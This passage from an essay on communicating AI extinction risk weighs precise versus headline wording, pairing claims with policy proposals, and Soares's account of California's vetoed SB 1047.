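Authors can say exactly which version of the claim they are making. "Nobody will make superintelligence safe in time" is more likely to be true than "nobody ever can", and it gives funders no reason to abandon safety research. In the model above, raising $q$ from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the expected gain to $0.006V$ and lowers the loss to $0.004V$, so publicity becomes worthwhile. If the milder wording also halves the chance of relinquishment, the gain falls to $0.003V$ and publicity is a mistake again. But if the wording reduces the harm too, lowering $r$ from 0.01 to 0.005, the loss is only $0.002V$ and publicity is still worthwhile.

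Journalists will shorten a precise claim, so it's worth writing the short version for them. "Nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe" fits in a headline and is still true when quoted alone.

The last option is to pair the claim with a proposal. Research on frightening messages suggests that this would make people less likely to push the fear out of their minds. The proposal has to match the seriousness of the claim. Soares had friends who were drafting SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports, and he advised them to be much more explicit about extinction. They didn't do so, and the governor vetoed the bill in 2024. One of the drafters concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares thinks politicians thought it was meant to protect established companies from competition, because nobody who expected everyone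 to die would ask for annual reports. He concedes that the veto fits both explanations.

A proposal can also make the claim easier to dismiss. One reader of *Lying is cowardice, not strategy* thought that climate scientists had helped their cause by saying publicly that the danger was real, but that pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy had hurt it. Another said that inexperienced campaigners in Washington can spoil a good policy by presenting it badly. In that reader's account, when a more established group offers something similar six months later, officials already associate the idea with fools.

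The impossibility argument and any policy proposal based on it could be published separately. A mathematician who can prove that nobody can control a superintelligence may know nothing about treaties, and opponents shouldn't be able to use a flaw in a proposed treaty against the theorem. Campaigners who rely on the proof could then state both their ideal outcome, such as a permanent worldwide ban, and what they are asking for now.
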